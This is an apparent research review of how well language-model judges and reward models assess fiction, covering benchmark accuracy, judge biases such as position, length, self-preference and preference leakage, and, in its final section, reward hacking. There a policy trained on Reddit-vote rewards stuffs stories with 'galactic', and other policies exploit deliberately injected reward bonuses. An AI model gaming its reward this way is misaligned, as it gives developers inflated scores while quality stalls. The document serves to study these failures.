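Reddit votes are an imperfect measure of writing quality. Fein and colleagues note that votes also depend on the time of posting, the author's reputation and social dynamics on the forum. They cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. They also read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. One winner, written to a 50-word limit, describes a singer bowing to thunderous applause, then reveals that the singer is in the shower. Many readers enjoy such endings, but a reward model trained on these votes will score them higher than a literary editor would.

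The researchers then tested whether the trained scalar reward model's rankings also matched human preferences for stories written by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers judged each pair, and they preferred the reward model's top choice 56% of the time. In the 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this check. A rate of 56% is low for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories, but if the crowdworkers seldom agreed with one another, a perfect judge could not have scored much higher.

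The published version of *LitBench* (2026) also reports how its best reward model performed on five other sets of writing comparisons, which consist largely of edited, model-written drafts. The model scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. It had learned to predict which human-written story Reddit users would vote for, and most of that skill did not transfer to the other sets.

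General-purpose reward models do worse on Reddit stories. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available ones in *EnGRICH*, and the models picked the winning story in 57% to 70% of LitBench pairs. On writing comparisons from LM Arena, where the public votes between two models' answers, they scored between 53% and 59%. The researchers' own model, trained partly on people's written critiques, reached 70% on LitBench and 65% on LM Arena.

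### Model-written texts ranked by trained annotators

Scores were much lower on WritingPreferenceBench. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced this benchmark to measure taste separately from the ability to spot mistakes. Two creative-writing instructors drafted requests in 51 categories, from poems and fairy tales to product reviews and eulogies. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request, and a filter removed about 15% of them for serious errors or for ignoring the request.

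Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit for publication and 2 meant competent but predictable. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point. The final set has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

Scalar reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and untrained judges 53.9%. Noise in the human labels cannot explain these low scores. Three trained annotators labelled each pair and the closest cases were removed, so a judge with the same preferences should score around 90%. The 81.8% reported for generative reward models comes from a single model, and only in English.

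| Scorer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four scalar reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Fourteen untrained judges, average | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The three generative models averaged about 65% across both languages. The average for the four scalar models should also be treated with caution. Two of them, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have published English results that are identical to the first decimal place in seven of the eight genres. Such different models are very unlikely to produce the same seven numbers, so one row probably contains a copying error. AceMath was also built to score mathematics, so it is an odd choice to represent reward models for writing.

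Ying and colleagues conclude that a model may need to reason before it can judge taste. But among the untrained judges they tested, those that reasoned explicitly did no better than the others. On the Reddit stories, training a reward model to reason first lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. Li and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model from the RM-R1 family on the same stories, and it scored only 65%. The success of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B therefore needs another explanation, or at least a replication.

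Length is one possible explanation. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but in English the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Some very long preferred texts account for much of this gap, and the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Even so, a model that tended to choose the longer text would probably beat chance, so the other models' poor scores are more striking and the 81.8% is harder to interpret.

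### Differences between genres and languages

Accuracy also varied widely by genre. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on unstable, genre-specific patterns, but some of the largest differences come from very few texts. AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry corresponds to 2 correct choices out of 11. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, but the percentages imply that there were only about 23 pairs, and all the judges scored the same ones.

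The results for larger genres are more informative. The judges averaged 66% on Chinese fiction and 53% on English fiction. On promotional writing, such as advertisements, speeches and blog posts, they averaged 38% in Chinese and 60% in English. All 14 judges scored below 50% on the Chinese promotional texts, which included more than 100 pairs. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the judges seem to have favoured something the annotators disliked.

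OpenAI's o3 shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It agreed with the annotators on 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, about four standard errors below chance. One possible reason is that the annotators had a scoring guide that penalised rigid templates, such as a subheading on every paragraph, and technical words like "quantum" in texts unrelated to science. These habits are common in model-written prose, and an automated judge may rate them as signs of good organisation or sophistication.

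Agreement was also weak in Persian, a less widely used language, especially on how attractive readers found the texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score 200 short literary texts that five people had also scored. They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the texts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.40 for originality but 0.07 for attractiveness, so the models' scores were almost useless for predicting which texts people found appealing.

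Results did not consistently improve when a model was given scored examples, when three models voted, or when models debated their scores. Small changes in wording also changed the scores a great deal. When the researchers paraphrased the question about how many ideas a text contained, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores correlated at only 0.33 with its old ones. For elaboration, a program that counted the distinct words in each text, excluding common ones such as "the", correlated at 0.67 with the human scores. On the human-written texts, it did significantly better than Claude, the strongest judge overall.

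### Newer judges on the same texts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models as judges on 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the accuracy below is the average of the two. A verdict "flips" when the judge chooses the same position both times, and therefore a different text each time.

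| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy with a rubric | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46% |

The scores are no better than those of the best 2025 judges. General ability does not seem to be the limiting factor, since Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the table and one of the oldest, came first, and GPT-5.2 came last. The rubrics made almost no difference for any model except GPT-5.2. This makes it less likely that the judges failed for lack of criteria, although a better rubric might have helped more.

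Some of the judges' errors come from the order of the two texts rather than their content. If a judge's verdict flips when the texts are swapped, the pair counts as half right, which pulls the judge's accuracy towards 50%. Without the flipped pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the annotators about 72% of the time. A developer could use only its stable verdicts, but would lose 62% of the pairs. Kimi-K2.6 was consistent, but by the same calculation it agreed with the annotators only 57% of the time.

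None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may judge fiction better, but the results so far give no reason to assume that they do.

### Why the two tests disagree

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini both agreed with Reddit voters more often than with the WritingPreferenceBench annotators. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the voters on 71% of pairs and with the annotators on 49% of English pairs, while o4-mini's figures were 70% and 57%. The gap remains when the WritingPreferenceBench pairs are limited to English fiction, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 41% and o4-mini 56%.

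One likely cause is the difference between the texts. Stories by amateur writers differ in obvious ways, and Fein and colleagues found that many losing stories were dry or confusing. WritingPreferenceBench contains only model-written texts that have passed a filter for errors, so most are fluent and complete, and a judge has fewer obvious weaknesses to notice.

The labels also differ. Some of the LitBench prompts asked language models to predict what is popular online, which they have probably learned a lot about. The WritingPreferenceBench annotators applied a stricter standard, under which a well-made but predictable story loses to an original one. Only four people labelled the English texts, so the standard may partly reflect their personal tastes. No experiment has yet varied the texts and the labels separately to show how much each contributes.

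WritingPreferenceBench is the closer guide to how a judge will perform in training. During reinforcement learning, a judge compares answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, and those are even more alike than answers from 20 different models. The judge also has to score close cases, which WritingPreferenceBench leaves out.

### Choosing the best of four stories

*StoryAlign* includes a test of 1,133 prompts, each with four stories from which the judge must pick the best. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Among existing models, GPT-4o did best at 66.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.8%. The researchers' own model, StoryReward, reached 75.0%. Several scalar reward models did worse than guessing, including one at 14.9%.

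These percentages are not comparable with accuracy on pairs, because the judge has to prefer the best story to each of three others. If the three comparisons were independent, a judge that got each one right 87% of the time would find the best story 66% of the time (0.87³ ≈ 0.66). The comparisons are related, so this conversion is rough, but by this measure GPT-4o appears far better than any judge on WritingPreferenceBench.

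The labels probably explain part of the difference. Four language models first ranked the stories. If their rankings were similar enough, the majority's choice became the label after a person checked it. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. A person is more likely to accept a proposed answer than to arrive at it independently, so the test partly measures whether a judge agrees with other models. GPT-4o did better when the best story stood out for its fluency (73%) than for its creativity (64%), and existing models generally did worse when the best story was human-written.

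A separate check of StoryReward avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked all 16 without help from a model. StoryReward and several other reward models then each chose one. StoryReward's choice ranked below each competitor's in fewer than 30% of cases. This suggests training on story preferences improves selection among model-written stories, at least when one model has written them all.

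### Judges and professional writers

A 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues first raised serious doubts about how well models match expert readers. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that experts, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 all judged fiction using a test of creative writing that covers fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The correlation between the models' verdicts and the experts' was close to zero.

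The experts agreed with one another only moderately, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.41, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If half of the experts' verdicts were positive, two experts would have agreed about 70% of the time. They therefore shared a standard that the models' verdicts did not reflect, and disagreement among experts cannot explain the near-zero correlation between their verdicts and the models'.

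Those models are now several generations old, but later ones have also had trouble matching professionals. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a consistent verdict that matched a screenwriter's on only about a third of the pairs. In a small September 2026 test for *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, human reviewers and a model compared 30 pairs of texts, with ties allowed. They agreed on 63% of pairs about which text followed its instructions better, but on only 40% about which was better written. The weighted kappa for writing quality was 0.08, barely above chance.

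When the researchers reversed the order of the texts in that test, the model gave the same judgement of writing quality 83% of the time, compared with 77% for instruction-following. Its judgements were not random, but it agreed with people less on writing quality, even though it was more consistent there. A judge's consistency is therefore poor evidence that readers agree with it. Only one person reviewed each pair, however, so some of the disagreement may come from the reviewers.

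Automated judges do better on questions about a story's structure. For *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated 200 stories on criteria from narrative theory, such as whether the events follow logically and whether the story is complete. Its ratings correlated at 0.44 on average with the median of three human annotators. The correlation between one annotator and the median of the other two was 0.40, so the model seems to have matched people about as well as they matched each other. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because a median of three people is a more reliable target than a median of two.

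Whether an automated judge works can depend on how the question is worded. A pilot for *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether models could tell a very short story from a ruined copy. The check worked when the prompt asked which story was "better" and failed when it asked which was "more creative". Perhaps the models took the damaged text to be creative because it looked unusual.

The survey reports that models' ratings correlate strongly with people's when the task is to rank story-writing systems, but only weakly or moderately for individual stories. Averaging over many stories cancels much of the random error. A developer can therefore use a judge to tell which of two systems writes better stories overall and still get a poor training signal from it, because GRPO depends on score differences between individual stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large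 Language Models* (2026), a model gave every machine-written story the same score on some dimensions of creativity, even though different models had written them, and such scores would provide no training signal for GRPO.

### Which readers to match

How closely an automated judge matches human readers also depends on who the readers are, and a judge that matches one group well may match another badly. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares earlier studies and finds that ordinary readers often liked AI-written texts as much as human ones or more, in one case even when the human author was Shakespeare, while literary experts consistently preferred the work of professional writers. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) reports a similar divide between literary experts and enthusiasts in how they evaluated very short Spanish stories.

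Expert preferences are not a fixed standard either. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), researchers interviewed 21 writers who had preferred an AI-generated text without knowing its origin. Some began to question their criteria for good writing when they found out, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Labels that professionals gave a few years ago, when AI prose was easier to recognise, may not predict how they would judge today's models.

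## Systematic biases of automated judges

Automated judges disagree with readers partly at random and partly because of biases that consistently push their verdicts in one direction. Researchers can measure some of these biases without readers by changing a detail that should not matter, such as which story comes first, and checking whether the verdict changes. Length and style are harder to test because readers care about them too.

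### Display order

Position bias is a tendency to choose a text because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual measure is the share of verdicts that flip when the two texts swap places, which would be 50% for a judge choosing at random. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to name a winner, this share ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

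A high flip rate can result from a strong pull towards one position or from a judge finding two texts about equally good. Counting which position wins helps to separate the two causes. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports that judges comparing overall quality chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 16.4% of pairs, and whichever came second on 5.4%. Indecision alone would make these figures about equal, so a pull towards the first position probably accounts for about 11% of pairs. The imbalance was smaller when judges chose the more natural-sounding answer (13.2% and 8.6%), but they favoured the first position on every criterion and in every language tested.

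Averaging results over the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, cancels a constant bias toward one position but doubles the number of calls to the judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes CalibraEval, which adjusts the probabilities the judge assigns to the options so that its verdicts depend less on their positions and labels. Allowing ties does not fully solve the problem, since a judge can call a pair equal in one order and name a winner in the other. Scoring each text separately avoids display order effects, but it gave Jiang and colleagues many tied scores.

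### Length

*BiasScope* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter text regardless of content quality. Automated judges usually favour longer text, but so do many readers, so a judge that often picks the longer answer is not necessarily biased. A fairer measure is how much more often the judge picks the longer answer than people do on the same pairs.

By that measure, *PRIMEAPE* found large differences between judges. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about 2 points less than people did. The average excess was 4.7 points, but judges varied too much for a developer to assume one correction will suit them all.

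The usual correction estimates how a comparison would have turned out between texts of equal length. A simple version adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(q + γ · d)

Here q is the difference in quality, d is the difference in length, and γ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The researchers estimate γ from many verdicts. Setting d to zero removes the effect of length. Suppose a trained policy beats its starting model 70% of the time, which corresponds to a total of 0.85 inside the brackets. If length contributes 0.40 of that, the corrected win rate is σ(0.45), or about 61%.

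The correction can also remove real improvements. If a story is longer because the writer added a scene that readers love, the correction will treat part of the scene's appeal as length bias. Comparing the judge's preferences with readers' avoids this, but requires human labels. For training, it is often simpler to set a word limit, or to balance the labelled pairs so that longer and shorter texts win equally often, as Fein and colleagues did with Reddit stories.

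### A judge's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. It matters most when one model both writes and grades, as in the self-rewarding experiments. A judge that scores its own stories above another model's isn't necessarily biased, though, because its stories may be better.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures a judge's bias in scoring its own answers as the difference between its scores and "gold" judgements, which stand in for the answers' actual quality. In fiction, however, the gold judgements would have to come from readers, who often disagree.

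*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference in medical answers by subtracting the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it from the average rank other models give it, after correcting for display order. If the other models place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is two places. A model can therefore rank its own strong answers highly without being penalized, and can still show self-preference if its answers are weak. This method needs no human labels, but it cannot detect a preference that all the models share.

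Judges also respond to what they are told about authorship. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another model's biases verdicts in both directions. *BiasScope* lists a related effect, in which a judge assesses the same content differently under a well-known model's name than under an anonymous one. Removing the names prevents both problems, but a judge may still recognise its own style.

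### Is it the author or the predictability?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made self-recognition central to the debate about why models prefer their own text. But a model might also prefer its own text because that text is easy for it to predict.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, with lower values meaning more predictable text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 25% has a surprise of 1.39. The text's perplexity is e raised to the average surprise of its tokens. An average surprise of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

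Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated the effect of authorship from that of predictability. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often each judge chose the first answer in each group. They then split the pairs by whether they included the judge's own text. If authorship itself mattered, a judge would choose its own text more often than an equally predictable text by another model.

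One study concluded that model judges favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text that was predictable to them, regardless of who had written it. Their own text was usually more predictable to them. Human verdicts also varied with perplexity, but less than those of any model tested. If this is right, using a different model as the judge helps only if the policy's writing is less predictable to that model.

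Later results suggest that predictability only partly explains self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, where self-preference should have disappeared if predictability fully explained it. On a measure where 1 means none, self-preference was 1.03 for medical answers but 1.48 for programming tasks. The programming figure rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly recognised as its own. Recognition may not be the cause, since the outputs a judge recognises may also be the most typical of its style. These judges worked from rubrics, so explicit criteria evidently do not eliminate self-preference.

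*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) directly measured how a judge's preferences related to the predictability of the answers, which could be in different languages. The correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so predictability accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

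*Beyond the Surface* identifies the style of the answers and the judge's later training as factors that can reduce self-preference. For example, a developer could have a third model rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge compares them. This makes sense for factual advice, but for a poem it would remove much of what the judge is supposed to assess.

### Preference leakage between related models

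A judge can also favour a policy that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues named this effect in *Preference Leakage* (2025). According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, they showed that judges favour models related to them through training data or lineage.

Suppose a developer uses model L to label pairs of stories and trains a policy on the labels. The policy learns to produce what L rates highly, including any features that readers don't value, such as ending every story with an echo of its first line. If L then judges the finished stories, it will reward those features again, and the policy's win rate will rise even if readers see no improvement. The same can happen if the final judge is another model from L's family, because the two share much of their training.

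Several experiments described earlier could have this problem. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the training pairs and to judge the results, and Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini during training and on HealthBench. Their scores may still reflect real improvements, but cannot show how much of each gain an unrelated judge would confirm. Human evaluation, as in *Rewarding Creativity*, is a better safeguard than switching to another company's model, because the two models may have learned from some of the same AI-written text, and outsiders seldom know enough about the training data to rule this out.

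### Following judges through training

If training makes a model write more predictably, it might also make the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Such a judge would give a policy no credit for learning to write more originally. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Arman Nik Khah and Arvin Bahreini, September 2026) tested this possibility by following two families of models through successive stages of training. Earlier studies had examined finished judges.

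The OLMo-2 and Zephyr models each have 7 billion parameters and publicly available checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each training stage. The researchers used three checkpoints from each family: the pretrained base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the version after DPO. They also used a final OLMo-2 version trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each of the seven checkpoints wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made.

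The stories became more predictable after training. The researchers measured this by scoring each story with the base model of the other family. Average surprisal per token was 7.0% to 9.2% lower for stories from OLMo-2's trained checkpoints than for those from its base model, and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr's. Zephyr's average fell from 2.105 to 1.581 after fine-tuning, which means the typical probability of each token rose from about 12% to 21%. Almost all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

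Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each story. They estimated how much those probabilities depended on predictability, holding length constant, and, separately, on length.

The judges also had to pass a competence check like the one in the pilot. They had to prefer an intact story to a word-shuffled copy at least 80% of the time.

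The first two columns of the table below give the published estimates in percentage points, assuming that the logarithms of length are natural. The first column shows how much more likely a judge was to pick the more predictable story in an average pair. A negative number means the judge was more likely to pick the less predictable one.

| Judge | Lean towards the predictable story, asked which is "better" | Gain from doubling a story's length, asked which is "more creative" | Prefers intact to scrambled story, "better" | Prefers intact to scrambled story, "more creative" |
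|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 2.3 | 0.3 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | 1.9 | 5.4 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 2.6 | 7.1 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 2.8 | 7.5 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | −0.8 | 8.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | −0.8 | 9.1 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | −2.5 | 14.0 | 98% | 40% |

Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. OLMo-2's preference grew by about half a point, and Zephyr's fell slightly. With only ten prompts, the experiment could have missed a modest increase. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval on the increase was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

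Sensitivity to length changed more. When choosing the more creative story, trained judges in both families favored longer stories more than their base models did. When choosing the better story, Zephyr also favored longer stories more after training, but OLMo-2 increasingly preferred the shorter one. A story that doubled in length lost about 5 points with the OLMo-2 base model and 11 with the final version.

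Display order also affected judgments more by the end of training. On questions about creativity, changing the order shifted the probability that OLMo-2 gave a story by an average of 15 points in the base model and 37 in the final version. For Zephyr, the shift grew from 15 to 21 points.

Every trained judge failed the competence check when asked which text was more creative, although all of them passed when asked which was better. When asked about creativity, most of them usually chose whichever text came first. The fine-tuned version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as a synonym for "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

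The question that worked was which story was better, but even then the judges preferred a story that answered the prompt to one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. A developer who trained with such a judge would need a separate check that the story follows the prompt.

These results come from two small models, so they may not apply to the much larger judges that developers commonly use. The stories were very short, and a limit of 220 tokens cut some of them off. No judge evaluated stories from its own model family, so the study does not test self-preference. Its result is compatible with that of Wataoka and colleagues, because pretraining could give a judge a preference for predictable text that later training preserves but does not strengthen.

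The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so a judge that preferred later-stage writing might appear to prefer predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create cleaner pairs from a single Zephyr model. Asking it for an improbable story produced writing that was no less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, worked but damaged some stories. In one, a character asked why a river was missing from the map, even though it had not existed for centuries.

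Some of the stories selected for being naturally less predictable also had broken logic. The two researchers, reading blind, preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. A judge that favours predictable text may therefore sometimes be favouring coherent text. To test taste alone, researchers would need unpredictable stories that people have already judged good.

### Human stories against machine stories

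Automated judges can also favour machine writing in general. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi compared 100 stories by Reddit users with 100 from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models. They had 115 people rate stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, and had Llama 3.3 70B rate the same stories one quality at a time. Neither the people nor the judge was told who had written them.

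| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Average of all 11 qualities | 3.15 | 3.30 | 4.49 | 4.89 |

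Readers' ratings of the two groups of stories differed by a statistically significant amount on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both differences favoured the machine stories. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11. The average gap was 0.40 points for the judge and 0.15 for readers, even though the judge's scores were so high that there was little room for a larger gap.

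Llama 3.3 70B had written none of the stories, so what the researchers call self-preference is more accurately described as a preference for the style that language models share. Predictability may partly explain this preference, because the judge's scores on all 11 qualities tended to fall as perplexity rose, meaning the text was less predictable. Readers' ratings showed a similar but weak pattern, so some of the judge's preference for predictable text matches theirs.

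The judge's creativity scores also seemed to reflect different qualities from readers' scores. Readers' ratings of overall creativity were closely related to their ratings of novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to elaboration, the richness of detail, and unrelated to surprise. On the human-written stories, the rank correlation between the judge's surprise scores and readers' was only 0.01. Training a policy on this judge's scores would reward added detail more than surprise.

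The human ratings also have weaknesses. Each story received only about two ratings, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers. Readers could choose English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, which may have made them look more like the machine writing. The two groups of stories also came from different prompts, and the study used only one judge.

A different judge might have shown less bias. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges of 200 short Persian texts, half written by ordinary people and half by GPT-3.5. GPT-4o tended to score the machine texts higher than the human ones. Preference leakage may have contributed, since GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are both OpenAI models, but the researchers did not test for it.

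GPT-4o and Claude differed most when judging the fluency of the human texts. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, GPT-4o's agreement with the average of two annotators was −0.26, and Claude's was 0.39. Tourajmehr and colleagues therefore chose Claude for the rest of their study. The check required human scores for only 200 texts, and a developer could do the same before choosing a judge for training.

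### Ornate style and literary nonsense

Some judges give high marks to writing that looks literary but means very little. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes an experiment by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig asked GPT models to rate short passages out of 10 for literary quality. He started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then created increasingly far-fetched versions by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon.

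The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. The models gave a high rating to one that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Heilig tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the latest at the time, and found that they consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

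The effect shows that these models do not simply prefer predictable text, since few readers would expect a cryptographic hash in that sentence. Zephyr's fine-tuned version failed in a similar way when it chose scrambled words as the more creative text. In both cases the models were judging an artistic quality, and they may have rated strangeness as skill. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because The Star gives no average scores or human ratings of the same sentences. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, told AFP it was not clear that people are very different.

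Other evidence suggests that fancy vocabulary alone isn't enough to earn a high score from an automated judge. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) weakened one feature at a time in five passages by famous authors, and DeepSeek R1 scored each version out of 10. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 for simplifying the structure and 2.3 for making the voice generic. R1 also rated news articles below literary prose, although the articles had longer words and sentences.

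R1's written reasoning nevertheless included praise for the vocabulary, so its stated reasons were a poor guide to what affected its scores. The result is harder to interpret because the passages were famous. R1 named the author or book for four of five literary texts in the first part of the study, and recognising a passage may have kept its score high after the words changed. The two experiments also involved different models and different kinds of change. Simplifying good prose tests whether a judge lowers its score when rich vocabulary is removed, while Heilig's experiment tests whether rich vocabulary can hide a lack of meaning.

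Before training begins, developers can test whether the judge prefers scrambled stories or ornate nonsense to good plain prose, and change the prompt or the judge if it does. A penalty for overwrought language can also help, though it only partly worked for Rajendhran and colleagues.

After GPT-5's release, some commentators suggested that its literary writing was full of impressive but incoherent images because OpenAI had trained it against model judges. This conjecture is plausible because Heilig's experiment shows that GPT models rate such prose highly, but a model could learn both to write this way and to rate it highly from the same text. The style could also come from human raters who skim and reward impressive phrases. To test the conjecture, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, one with model judges and one without, and compare their stories.

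## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge

Training can turn a bias that barely affects a judge's accuracy into the most obvious feature of a policy's writing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write stories for the LitBench prompts. The only reward was the score from a small reward model trained on Reddit votes. Reward models of this kind agree with the votes on up to 78% of pairs.

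The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps. The policy's score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a separate fiction test, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The policy's reasoning before each story also changed, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning texts that mentioned the Reddit forum where the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

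This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not improve. This reward was based on human votes, so using human labels does not prevent reward hacking.

### Why an accurate judge can be a poor reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

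score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's bias, and noise. Bias is whatever the judge adds for features that do not make the answer better, and noise is the remaining error. Bias and quality count equally toward the policy's reward, so training raises whichever is easier to raise. Reward hacking occurs when bias grows while true quality stays level or falls.

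A judge's accuracy on fixed examples depends on how common each feature is in those examples, and training changes how common those features are in the policy's outputs. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any story that ends with a claim that it is unforgettable, and 1% of test stories end this way, regardless of quality. About 2% of pairs then contain exactly one such story, and the bonus can cause an error only when that story is the worse one, which happens about half the time. The judge therefore loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

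Suppose a policy also ends 1% of its stories this way before it is trained on this judge with β = 0.1. The bonus multiplies the odds of such an ending by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so the ideal policy ends 60% of its stories that way.

To study how such biases take hold, Wang and colleagues deliberately added them to the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. They tried each feature on an instruction-following task and a medical one. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell.

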